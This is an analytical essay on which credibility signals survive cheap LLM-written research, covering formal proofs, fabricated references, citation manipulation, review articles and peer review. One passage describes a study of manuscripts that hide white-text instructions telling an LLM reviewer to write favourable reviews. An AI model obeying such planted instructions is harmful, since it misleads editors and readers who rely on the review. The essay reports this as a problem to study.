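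Oh and colleagues conclude that the reasoning in AI papers doesn't connect across the whole text, but their individual measures support this less clearly. The most successful measure, a count of sections, figures and tables never mentioned elsewhere in the paper, identified the AI paper in 90.5% of pairs. The measure of unsupported claims did so in only 58.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Every human paper in the comparison had also been accepted at a leading venue, so the scores may partly reflect differences between strong and weak papers rather than between human and AI writing.

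An author can also remove these defects without improving the research. When Oh and colleagues told an LLM what they were measuring, it added references to tables and sections throughout one paper's conclusion and deleted a repeated sentence from another passage, along with four citations. A version that kept only changes that the experiment records supported made better repairs, but a reader with only the finished paper would struggle to tell the two kinds of revision apart.

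### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is different because a reader can sometimes test a result directly. In the programming language Lean, an author can write a theorem and its proof, and a small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The program rejects an invalid proof however well it reads. Readers can therefore believe a proof that passes, even if it took no effort to write.

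Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the paper's claim. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Lean will accept a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. An author can also start from contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. An expert still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the words in the paper, which is usually much quicker than checking the proof.

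On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems and chose the results it considered significant. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Choosing the best results from 4,000 attempts would invalidate a set of statistical tests, as it does with NHANES. But a correctly checked proof is valid no matter how many other attempts failed. If nobody has checked the proof, the selection matters, because the model may have produced a persuasive mistake and the company may have picked it.

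Many of the manuscripts, but not all, came with Lean proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative's statement that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The error was in one of the three, and the other two depended on that paper.

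The 722 manuscripts also contain fewer than 722 separate results. OpenAI grouped them into 372 families, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include consequences of the main result or alternative proofs of it. An alternative proof adds some evidence if nobody has checked the first one. Once Lean has verified a proof of the right statement, further proofs may teach mathematicians something but cannot make the theorem more certain.

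Mathematicians disagreed about OpenAI's release. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who proved the result on the Riemann hypothesis would deserve "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as an editor, he would have thrown it away.

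Much of this criticism is about what a proof is for. Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true and reuse the ideas in its proof, and knowing that the proof passes Lean's check doesn't help them do either. An unreadable proof is less of a problem for an outsider who needs to know only whether the theorem holds, as long as an expert has confirmed that the formal statement matches the theorem.

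Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions. The owner of the website that lists the problems had marked them as open only because he did not know of those solutions.

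Being able to check results may encourage people to write more papers. Nee and colleagues found that arXiv's mathematics listings grew by 33.5% between the first eight months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, about twice as fast as physics. They suggest that AI is especially useful where authors can verify its output. But arXiv does not require formal proofs, so a count of its mathematics papers includes claims that no computer has checked.

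### New data, preregistration and replication

A proof assistant cannot confirm that a researcher counted dead bees correctly. For empirical claims, the best substitute is a record of the data's origin that people other than the author can confirm. A field trial involves a landowner, beekeepers, dated samples and perhaps an outside laboratory. The record becomes harder and more expensive to fake with each person or laboratory a forger must invent or bribe.

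A description of the source is not enough to show that data are real. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine that claimed to use records of 96,000 COVID-19 patients from 671 hospitals. Three of the four authors retracted it less than two weeks later, after Surgisphere, the company that had supplied the data, refused to give independent auditors the full dataset. A forger could also supply raw files with convincing dates and instrument readings, so the record helps only if somebody contacts the hospitals or the landowner. A traceable origin also doesn't show that the data are new, because a paper can reuse a well-known public dataset such as NHANES.

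Preregistration limits how freely authors can search for a result, because they publish a dated hypothesis and analysis plan, ideally before collecting any data. In the earlier example, this would keep the likelihood ratio at 16 instead of 1.6. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large heart-disease trials in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. Afterwards, when researchers had to register their trials, only 2 of 25 reported one. Other changes may have contributed, such as better standard treatment in the comparison groups.

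NHANES doesn't require researchers to register their analyses, and a voluntary registration would be easy to fake. An author could run thousands of tests on the public data, find one that works, and register it the next day as a prediction. She could also register many plans and mention only the successful one. Some authors overstate what they registered. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (2023) credited rigorous methods, including preregistration, for its results. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted it in 2024, partly because its authors had not preregistered the analyses behind their main claim. A registration is more trustworthy if it predates the data and if the reader, or someone she relies on, has compared it with the paper.

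Independent replication, in which another team repeats a study with new data, can expose errors that checking the original paper would not find. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), a large collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. Significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. Rerunning a study's code on its original data is a weaker test, which AI agents can make much easier. It would catch numbers that do not match the output, like those that Zhang and colleagues found, but not an unrepresentative sample or an invented dataset.

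Replications can be fake too. A paper mill could invent data that confirm a well-known result, and few referees would question it. Or the two studies may not be independent, because the same company paid for both or the same people appear in both samples. Anyone who reads only the titles could mistake the six papers on kidney disease for one discovery and five successful replications.

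## What do reference lists, citation counts and review articles still show?

An outsider who can't tell a real replication from a repeated analysis may look instead at the work a paper cites, the papers that cite it, and the reviews that cover its topic. Citing and reviewing papers used to take researchers time, but an LLM can now do much of the work.

### Invented references

A list of 50 relevant references used to suggest that the author knew her field, because somebody had to find the papers, but it never proved that she had read them. Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury studied misprints in citations to a well-known physics paper in *Read before you cite!* (2003). The 196 faulty citations contained only 45 different misprints, so many authors had apparently copied the reference from somebody else's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only about a fifth of those who cited the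 physics paper had read it.

An LLM can produce a whole reference list in seconds, but some of the papers on it may not exist. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental health. Nearly 20% of the 176 references were made up. Many such references combine pieces of real ones. One such reference named a real psychologist who works on the topic, two of her co-authors, a real journal, and a plausible volume and page range.

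In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells a tool for finding invented references, published the results of a search of 4,841 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a leading machine-learning meeting. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 confirmed cases in just over 50 papers, 13 of them in a single paper. Some were easy to spot, with authors called "John Doe and Jane Smith" or "Firstname Lastname". At least three referees had reviewed each paper before the conference accepted it.

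Other searches found invented references well beyond machine learning. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined three computational linguistics conferences. Naddaf and Quill's analysis for *Nature* used a commercial tool to rank more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers by how suspicious their references looked. Reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 cited at least one work they could not locate. Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers for a letter in *The Lancet*.

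| Publications from 2025 | Share with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS conference | about 1.1% |
| Three computational linguistics conferences | 2.6% |
| Five large publishers, all subjects | at least 1.6% |
| Biomedical papers in PubMed Central | 0.2% |

The share of papers with fabricated references is rising quickly. At the linguistics conferences it was about 0.3% in 2024. In the biomedical papers it rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

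### Why the two largest audits disagree

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up the titles of 111 million references in large databases and on Google Scholar. The references came from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Because misprints and obscure sources had always left some titles unmatched, they counted only the rise in unmatched titles since LLMs arrived. By August 2025 this excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. They estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

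Both audits covered PubMed Central, but their results differ by a factor of about 65. An excess of 0.27% is about one reference in 370, while Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabrications among 97.1 million references, or about one in 24,000. Their figure includes earlier years, when fabrications were rarer, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

The audits also used different definitions, which Badalova and Mayr (2026) compare in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. Topaz and colleagues checked only references that came with a standard identifier, so they missed any invented reference without one. According to *Practical Neurology*, they estimated how many of their flagged references were really fake, but not how many fakes they missed. Zhao and colleagues used a broader definition, but their estimate would be too high if authors had also begun to cite more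 real works that the databases don't cover. The true rate in biomedicine probably lies between the two estimates.

Even the higher estimates would not change the councillor's total much. If 2% of papers contain an invented reference, about 4 of her 200 papers do, and those papers may still report real research. It would be more useful for her to ask what she can infer about a paper from an invented reference in it.

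### What a clean list shows

An invented reference is strong evidence that nobody checked the list, because checking whether a paper exists takes a minute or two. Suppose careful authors let one through in 1 paper in 1,000 and careless authors in 1 paper in 20. Finding an invented reference multiplies the odds that the author was careless by 0.05 / 0.001 = 50. Finding none multiplies the odds that the author was careful by only 0.999 / 0.95, or about 1.05. Most careless authors also produce clean lists, so a clean list is weak evidence that anyone read the papers on it.

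Manuscripts with careless references seem more likely to have other faults. Zhao and colleagues examined about 31,000 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found invented references at 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. The moderators do not check reference lists systematically, so they probably rejected most of these manuscripts for other reasons.

Invented references can also have more innocent explanations. Naddaf and Quill report that a dental paper cited a garbled version of a preprint by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. One of the paper's authors said that an LLM had suggested the reference and that it did not affect the conclusions, and the journal corrected it. Asking an LLM to format a list of real references can also introduce errors. An invented reference is therefore a good reason to check the rest of a paper, but it does not show that the data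 are false.

Publishers have started to screen for invented references, which makes a clean list in a journal even less informative about the author. The head of one screening company told Naddaf and Quill that his tool flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in published papers. Zhao and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Both findings could be true if journals mostly reject such manuscripts rather than correct them, since the comparison by Zhao and colleagues would not include rejected preprints.

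Automatic checks also raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tried five free tools on 104 references, of which 33 had serious errors. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the other 71, so its warning has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, reported that 17% of the references in 50 AI survey papers could not be traced. But İlter attributes 78.5% of those failures to garbled text extraction and only 5.1% to invention, which is less than 1% of all the references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, began with 464 suspicious references and could confirm that 30 were invented.

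A real reference that doesn't support the sentence it follows is a more serious problem than an invented one. Zhao and colleagues consider it more common and much harder to detect. Choosing references that support the text is also the only part of compiling a reference list that still takes knowledge of the field. A councillor who wants to test a paper would learn more by asking a toxicologist to check three of its references against the text than by confirming that all 50 exist.

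### Cheap papers make cheap citations

A citation count used to be harder to inflate than a reference list, because the citations had to come from other people's papers. To gain 50 citations, an author needed other researchers to find her work worth mentioning, or someone willing to write papers just to cite her. In the earlier example, the time needed to imitate a paper fell from 100 hours to 5. If each fake paper has 50 references, each fake citation now takes six minutes instead of two hours.

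Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, tested how easily someone could exploit this. They first emailed more than 30,000 academics at ten highly ranked universities to ask how they judge candidates for jobs and promotions. Most of the 574 who replied considered citations, and over 60% of those who did got their numbers mainly from Google Scholar, a free search engine that indexes scholarly documents from across the web. Fewer than 2% replied, so these percentages are uncertain.

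They then collected about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles and looked for sudden jumps in citations. They matched each of five suspicious authors with a similar researcher in the same field. Scopus, a database that selects the journals it covers, was missing 96% of the suspicious authors' citations from their peak year, compared with 43% for the matched researchers. Ten papers each cited the same 45 works by one suspicious author. In 18 of the 50 citing papers that the team examined, the references to the suspicious author appeared only in the bibliography.

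For the next test, Ibrahim and colleagues invented a researcher at an invented university. They had ChatGPT write 20 papers on fake news under his name, citing only one another and nonexistent papers attributed to him. They posted the papers on three preprint websites. Google Scholar credited him with 380 citations and ranked him 36th among researchers on fake news. One website deleted the papers after two weeks, but the citations remained.

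The number of citations such a group can produce grows faster than the number of papers. If n papers all cite one another, they produce n × (n − 1) citations, which is 380 for 20 papers and 1,560 for 40. Doubling the number of papers roughly quadruples the citations, as long as reference lists can keep getting longer.

Finally, the team paid a company $300 for 50 citations to the same invented researcher. The citations appeared within weeks in five papers, four of which were in one special issue of a journal that mainly covers chemistry. The same papers also contained suspicious blocks of citations to other researchers, so the company was probably filling several orders at once.

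This shows that someone can buy citations, but not how many researchers do. The five authors were chosen because they looked suspicious, so they can't show what a typical profile looks like. Citation manipulation doesn't require LLMs, which mainly make the fake papers harder to recognise. Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, recalls that a fictitious scientist named Ike Antkare became one of the most cited in the world 15 years earlier, and that a cat had recently acquired a citation record too. ALPSP's *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, a blog post from a publishers' association, claims that paper mills are turning to selling packages of 10, 25 or 50 citations because authors no longer need to pay for writing, but it gives no measurements.

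Ibrahim and colleagues propose detecting bulk citations with a citation concentration index, the largest number n such that n papers each cite a researcher at least n times. The five suspicious authors scored at least 23, whereas 99% of the researchers in a large database who had at least 100 citations scored 12 or less. Pioneers of a field can also score highly, because later papers often cite many of their works together. The index also works only while sellers place many citations to one customer in each paper, and they could spread those citations over more papers if papers were easy to produce.

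An unusual citation count doesn't show who manipulated it. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* reports that the data scientist Elle O'Brien found a reworded copy of her own preprint on SSRN under six invented names. The copy's references included many irrelevant works by a few researchers. Two of them denied any involvement and said they had asked for such papers to be removed. O'Brien's colleagues pointed out that somebody could use fake citations to discredit a rival.

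### Which works do LLMs cite?

Honest authors can also make citation counts less informative by letting an LLM choose their references. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2024), Andres Algaba and colleagues hid the references in recent machine-learning papers and asked LLMs to suggest works to cite in their place. The suggestions resembled the original references but favoured highly cited works even more strongly. This held after the researchers controlled for publication year, venue and other factors.

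Zhao and colleagues found a similar preference in published papers. Real researchers named in invented references had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. The real references in the same papers also favoured prominent researchers, but this is only suggestive, because nobody knows which of them an LLM supplied, and less experienced authors may cite prominent researchers even without an LLM.

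These results seem to conflict with those of Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that authors cited slightly less famous works after adopting an LLM. The difference may depend on how people use LLMs. An LLM that answers from memory tends to recall papers that many others have discussed, while one that searches a database can find obscure ones. Zhao and colleagues also looked specifically at papers whose authors had failed to check the reference list.

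If LLMs do favour famous papers, later citations add less evidence than earlier ones. Suppose 100 authors each ask an LLM for a source on the same point, and it gives 90 of them the same well-known paper. The paper gains 90 citations, but no more people have judged it. In Goldman's terms, these authors are close to blind followers of the same leader. The paper's higher count then makes an LLM more likely to recommend it again.

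A citation is still informative when the later author had to rely on the result, as the chemist did in the earlier example, but a citation count doesn't distinguish these citations from the rest. The count therefore mostly measures attention, and readers can no longer safely assume that the attention came from people.

### Too many reviews before LLMs

A review article seems to solve the councillor's problem, because a specialist has already read the 200 papers for her. Producing a review used to take a long time. In *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews* (2017), Rohit Borah and colleagues examined 195 medical reviews. The average review had five authors and took 67 weeks from registration to publication.

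Although reviews take that much work, researchers have published many redundant ones. In *The Mass Production of Redundant, Misleading, and Conflicted Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses* (2016), the epidemiologist John Ioannidis calculated that the annual number of systematic reviews grew by more than 2,700% between 1991 and 2014, compared with 153% for all papers in the same database. Some topics had more than 20 meta-analyses, and researchers published 185 on antidepressants for depression in about seven years. Many of their authors worked for the drugs' manufacturers or had other ties to them.

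Ioannidis guessed that only about 3% of meta-analyses were both sound and clinically useful. This was a rough personal estimate, but the overlap between reviews is easy to confirm. Two reviews of the same trials share every error in those trials, just as six papers on one survey share the survey's errors. Well before 2022, anyone who counted reviews was counting some evidence many times, and the effort that went into a review had not ensured that it added anything.

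### arXiv's rule on review articles

On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced that its computer-science section would take review articles and position papers (which argue for an opinion) only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. arXiv said that LLMs had made such papers quick to write and that its volunteer moderators were receiving too many. It published no figures to support these claims.

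Elazar and Antoniak (2026) tested the claim in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, using a large sample of arXiv papers from 2020 to 2025. They used an LLM to separate reviews and position papers from other papers by title and abstract. Pangram, the detector used at *Organization Science*, then classed each abstract in a smaller sample as AI-written or not. For computer science in 2025, it flagged the abstracts of 43.3% of reviews and 23.3% of other papers. A second method, based on how often certain adjectives appear, gave 28.2% and 18.9%.

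Elazar and Antoniak estimate, however, that arXiv's computer-science section had about 4,800 AI-written reviews and 26,800 other AI-written papers. Even a complete ban on reviews would therefore have removed only about 15% of the AI-written papers. They conclude that the rule makes little sense if its purpose is to save moderators' time.

The rule also affects some fields much more than others. Reviews and position papers made up 49.2% of papers in Computers and Society but only 2.4% in Computer Vision. The main contribution of a Computers and Society paper is often a literature synthesis or a policy argument, so the rule delays a large share of that field's serious work.

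Elazar and Antoniak could study only papers that arXiv had posted, which limits this conclusion. If moderators had already been rejecting many AI-written reviews, the sample would understate how many arXiv received. A review may also take longer to moderate than a paper with a new result. AI-written abstracts don't always belong to AI-written papers, either. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full texts of computer-science papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged 57.9% of them, including about half of the reviews in that group.

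The number of papers matters most to arXiv's moderators, but the reader of a review needs to know the percentage of reviews with AI-written abstracts. By either method, reviews are more likely than other papers to have one. An AI-written abstract doesn't make a review bad, since a specialist may have read everything and let an LLM write the summary. But the reader can no longer assume that a specialist spent months on a review just because it exists.

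### Reviews that a reader can check

How much a review still shows depends on what kind it is. In a narrative review, the author chooses which works to discuss and how much weight to give them. If the review discusses 60 papers on pesticides and bees, the councillor can't tell whether the author overlooked another 40 or left them out because their findings contradicted the author's view, so she has to trust the author's knowledge and fairness. An LLM can write a fluent narrative review without either, so this kind has lost the most value as a signal.

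A systematic review with a registered protocol gives the reader more to check. Before starting, the authors publish a dated plan that states the question, databases, search terms and rules for including a study. They later report how many studies they found and why they excluded some. A librarian who knows nothing about bees can rerun the search to see whether it returns the same papers, and a toxicologist can check a few of the exclusions.

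A systematic review can deserve belief even if it took little work, because others can check it. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), Christian Cao and colleagues reported that their system had repeated and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, which they estimated would have taken people about 12 years of work. The system also found eligible studies that the original reviewers had apparently missed. The developers tested their own system, but other researchers can check its list of studies against Cochrane's, which would not be possible with a narrative review.

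As with other preregistered work, somebody has to confirm that the authors wrote the plan before starting the review and then followed it, and the usual registry for health reviews does not judge the plan's quality. A reproducible search will find fabricated trials as readily as good ones, so reviewers still have to examine the data behind each study, as the mindfulness review did. Protocols also don't make several reviews independent, because teams that search the same databases for field trials on bees will find mostly the same trials.

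## What do peer review and the author's name still certify?

An LLM can write a paper, its reference list or a review article in an afternoon. But peer review also takes hours of other researchers' time, and a well-known author has spent years building a record. The councillor might therefore give more weight to papers labelled "peer reviewed", or to those by a toxicologist whose name she recognises.

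Peer review was an imprecise test even before LLMs could write papers, so an outsider could infer less from acceptance than she might have assumed. In 2021 the NeurIPS conference sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. They disagreed on 23% of the papers, and each rejected about half of those that the other accepted. Had they decided at random with the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%. The referees were choosing the best of many competent papers, so they might have agreed more often about which ones contained serious errors.

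### More submissions, less accurate reviews

Submissions to Elsevier's journals rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and those to Springer Nature's rose by more than 30%, to 3.1 million, according to company figures that Achim cites. In *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, Bergstrom and Gross (2025) use a mathematical model to explain how such growth can make reviews less accurate.

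As in the model of Tiokhin and colleagues, the cost of submitting keeps many weak papers away from an elite journal before any referee reads them. Here the journal has room for only a fixed share of all papers, and authors and referees both judge quality with some error. If publication there is worth v to an author and submitting costs her c, she submits when

probability of acceptance ≥ c/v

If v is five times c, she needs at least a 20% chance. The model then produces a feedback loop:

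1. Submissions increase, for example because preparing one takes less effort or because careers depend more on elite publications.
2. Editors ask their best referees to do more or invite less suitable ones, so reviews become less accurate.
3. Less accurate reviews give weak papers a better chance of acceptance, so more authors find it worthwhile to submit them.
4. The additional submissions take up more of the referees' time, and the accuracy of reviews falls further.

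The table shows the model's results for a journal with room for 20% of papers, starting from values that Bergstrom and Gross use in an example. Referee error is the typical size of a referee's mistake relative to how much papers differ in quality.

| Value of publication relative to cost (v/c) | Referee error | Share of authors who submit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 1 | 74% |
| 10 | 2 | 90% |

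Halving the cost of submitting raises the share of authors who submit from 55% to 74%. If the extra work then doubles the referees' error, the share rises to 90%, although the journal has no more room than before. The doubling is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how quickly accuracy falls as referees get busier.

Bergstrom and Gross think the loop probably wouldn't continue until every author submitted everything. It would more likely settle at a heavier workload, and a temporary surge in submissions would take longer to die down. Less accurate review doesn't always make the published papers worse, partly because authors who underrate their good papers become more willing to submit them.

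Authors can also send a rejected paper to another elite journal, where new referees review it. When reviews are inaccurate, an author learns little about her paper from a rejection, so she has more reason to try again. In a numerical example by Bergstrom and Gross, adding journals improved the published papers but gave referees more work. In the extreme case, authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try as many journals as they like. Only authors with the best papers then submit, and they continue until a journal accepts them. The prospect of repeated rejection deters everyone else, even though every submitted paper is eventually accepted.

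An editor can save referees' time by rejecting more papers without sending them for review. In the model, this helps authors, readers and referees if there is only one elite journal. When several journals share the same referees, each journal gets the full benefit of an extra review, but tiring the referees hurts all of them, so editors send out too many papers. Competition for authors also discourages any one journal from making submission more expensive.

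### When ambition stops identifying strong researchers

Achim describes a problem that could arise even if the number of submissions stayed the same. In his model, an editor decides how closely referees examine each submission, but she can judge a project only by its ambition. Researchers want close examination because it establishes the value of their work. The editor wants to reserve most of it for strong research, so in return she requires ambitious projects, which weak researchers find less worthwhile.

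Suppose a weak researcher would work up to three weeks to get close examination, and each additional analysis takes her a week. The editor can deter her from imitating a strong researcher by requiring four additional analyses. If AI cuts each analysis to a tenth of a week, the editor has to require more than 30. Referees must then check all of them, because an analysis nobody has checked adds no verified knowledge. Achim proves that, as production takes less effort, maintaining a given advantage for strong researchers eventually requires more reviewer time than any fixed budget allows.

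The editor can also make imitation less attractive by examining ambitious work less closely and modest work more closely. But this moves referees' time from strong research to weak research. In the model, referees volunteer more time when they expect each hour to contribute more to science, so they offer less when more of it goes to weak work.

Achim calls the result a verification bottleneck. Once papers are easy enough to produce, making them even easier to produce can't increase either the amount of verified knowledge or the time that referees offer, and may reduce both. This holds even if the editor always makes the best available decision. The decline can level off if she ends up treating all submissions alike. Under stronger assumptions about how efficiently referees can check ambitious work by good researchers, the decline continues indefinitely.

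When referees withdraw, they add to the original loss. Suppose 10% more reviewer time would yield about 5% more verified knowledge, and the burden of each additional hour on referees rises steadily. The total loss is then about a third larger than if referees kept offering the same amount of time.

The result depends on the editor's inability to see quality directly. If she could see it, weak researchers would gain nothing from imitating strong ones. Reducing the effort needed to produce research would then never reduce verified knowledge or reviewer time, and could increase both. Achim also assumes that AI reduces this effort without making an hour of reviewing less burdensome for the referee. Software that lets referees check a paper faster would allow them to verify more knowledge.

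Achim doesn't estimate how easy papers must be to produce before the decline begins, and the available data don't show referees withdrawing overall. In figures he cites from a large submission system, journals more than doubled their invitations to referees, while the share accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. If both changes happened over the same years, referees accepted about as many invitations as before, or slightly more, so editors may have received as many reviews.

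The model also fits honest researchers better than the customers of paper mills. An honest researcher with a weak project may still welcome careful review, while someone who has bought a fabricated paper would prefer that nobody read it closely.

### Approving papers that no referee has read

A journal with too few referees can either reject the papers they don't reach or have an AI tool check them. Fourie (2026) compares these two policies in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*. Readers in his model see only whether the journal approved a paper, not whether a person or the tool checked it.

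Suppose a journal receives 800 papers, of which 480 are good. Its referees read a random quarter of them and always judge correctly. They approve 120 good papers and reject 80 weak ones, leaving 360 good papers and 240 weak ones unread. If the journal rejects every unread paper, all the papers it accepts are good, but so are 53% of the papers it rejects.

Now suppose the journal has a tool that passes 75% of good papers and 20% of weak ones. The tool approves another 270 good papers and 48 weak ones. The share of good papers falls to 89% among approved papers and to 25% among the rest. An approved paper is now 64 percentage points more likely to be good than one without approval, up from 47, so approval makes more difference to an author's standing.

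The comparison reverses when good papers are scarce. If 20% of submissions are good, approval is worth 84 percentage points when the journal rejects unread papers and 52 when it uses the tool. With these error rates, the two policies are equally valuable to authors when 41% of submissions are good.

The councillor's interests differ from the authors'. If she reads only approved papers, she is better protected when the journal rejects everything its referees haven't read. But she then misses 360 good papers in the first example, which could change the balance of evidence. With the tool, the journal approves 81% of good papers and 15% of weak ones, so approval has a likelihood ratio of about 5.4.

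Authors can also run the tool themselves and correct whatever it would flag, without improving the research. If this is easy enough, every unread paper passes. The journal then approves all 480 good papers and 240 of the 320 weak ones, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.33. The value of approval to authors rises slightly, from 64 to 67 percentage points, because the tool no longer rejects any good papers. So authors could be satisfied with the system even though readers learn much less from a paper's approval.

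If corrections take more effort, some authors make them and others don't. The value of the tool's approval then depends on how much effort it takes to get past the tool. Suppose being known to have a good paper is worth 1, the effort of a correction is equivalent to losing 0.3, and displaying the approval takes no effort. A correction helps only if no referee reads the paper, which happens three times in four, so correcting and not correcting are equally good for an author only if approval is worth 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4. If it were worth more, every author with a flagged paper would correct it. A tool's approval may therefore give readers little information once authors have access to the tool, even if it performed well in trials before then.

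In August 2026, Refine, an AI referee that runs technical checks, announced partnerships with two leading economics publishers. The economist Luis Garicano predicted that authors would use it before submitting, so that "the AI referee will find nothing new". Authors who correct real errors this way still improve their papers. A journal can avoid the problem in Fourie's model by using the tool only after referees have accepted a paper. The model assumes that referees never make mistakes, which the NeurIPS experiment contradicts.

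### Reviews that an LLM wrote

A paper that went to referees may still have had little human scrutiny. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that LLMs had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences after ChatGPT's release. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and among referees who were less likely to answer authors' replies. This suggests some referees used LLMs to save time.

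The detection company Pangram later examined about 76,000 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and classed 21% as fully AI-generated. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) cites this estimate from a company post.

The estimate of the true share depends on the detector's error rates. If the detector catches 90% of AI-written reviews and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, a 21% result means that AI wrote about 22% of the reviews. If it wrongly flags 10% of human ones instead, AI wrote only about 14%, and people wrote roughly four in ten of the flagged reviews. Pangram reports very few false alarms, but it sells the detector and benefits from a reputation for accuracy.

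A detector also examines only a review's wording. One referee may study a paper for a day and ask an LLM to turn her notes into paragraphs. Another may have an LLM assess the paper and then rewrite the assessment in her own words. The detector would probably flag the first review and miss the second, although only the first referee evaluated the paper herself.

AI-assisted reviews may also be more generous. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona et al., 2024) compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same papers at the 2024 ICLR conference. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted one was higher in 53.4% of pairs. Papers near the acceptance threshold were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted if they received an AI-assisted review. These effects are small, and AI writing in reviews had no detectable effect on rejections at *Organization Science*.

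LLMs can do more damage by making reviews less independent. Three referees who pass on the same LLM's verdict provide no more evidence than one, just as Goldman's followers add no evidence for their leader's view by blindly repeating it. Fourie describes a similar result by the economist Joshua Gans, in which giving every referee the same AI report can leave an editor less informed, even though each referee becomes more accurate.

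Authors can also try to influence an LLM directly. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), by Zhicheng Lin, discusses 18 arXiv manuscripts that contained concealed instructions, some telling an LLM to write a favourable review. An LLM given the file could read, and might follow, instructions in white text on a white background that a human referee would not notice.

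### What a famous name adds

If review becomes less reliable, editors and readers have more reason to consider who wrote a paper. Achim's model supports this in principle. In the model, an editor who has reliable information about researchers before review can direct referees' time to strong work without demanding ever more ambitious projects. This information becomes more valuable as papers become easier to produce, and an author's record could provide some of it.

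*Nobel and Novice* (2022), by Jürgen Huber and colleagues, measured how strongly an author's name affects referees. Referees saw a finance manuscript that Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, had written with Sabiou Inoua, a little-known early-career researcher. The manuscript showed only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name. Of the referees who saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's.

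The referees may have been right to consider Smith's name. Someone who has done excellent work for decades is more likely to have written a good paper, and a referee can't check everything. But the experiment used only one paper, and nobody knows how good it was, so the results can't show whether the referees who saw Smith's name judged it more or less accurately than the other referees.

Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin found the same tendency in an experiment at a computer science conference, where two referees of each submission could see the authors' names and two could not. In *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (2017), they estimate that seeing a famous author's name multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by about 1.6.

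These results also mean that outsiders can easily count an author's name twice. A councillor may trust a paper because a famous toxicologist wrote it, and then trust it more because referees approved it. If the referees approved it partly because of the name, their approval adds less evidence than she thinks. A referee who did not know the name would give her a more independent opinion.

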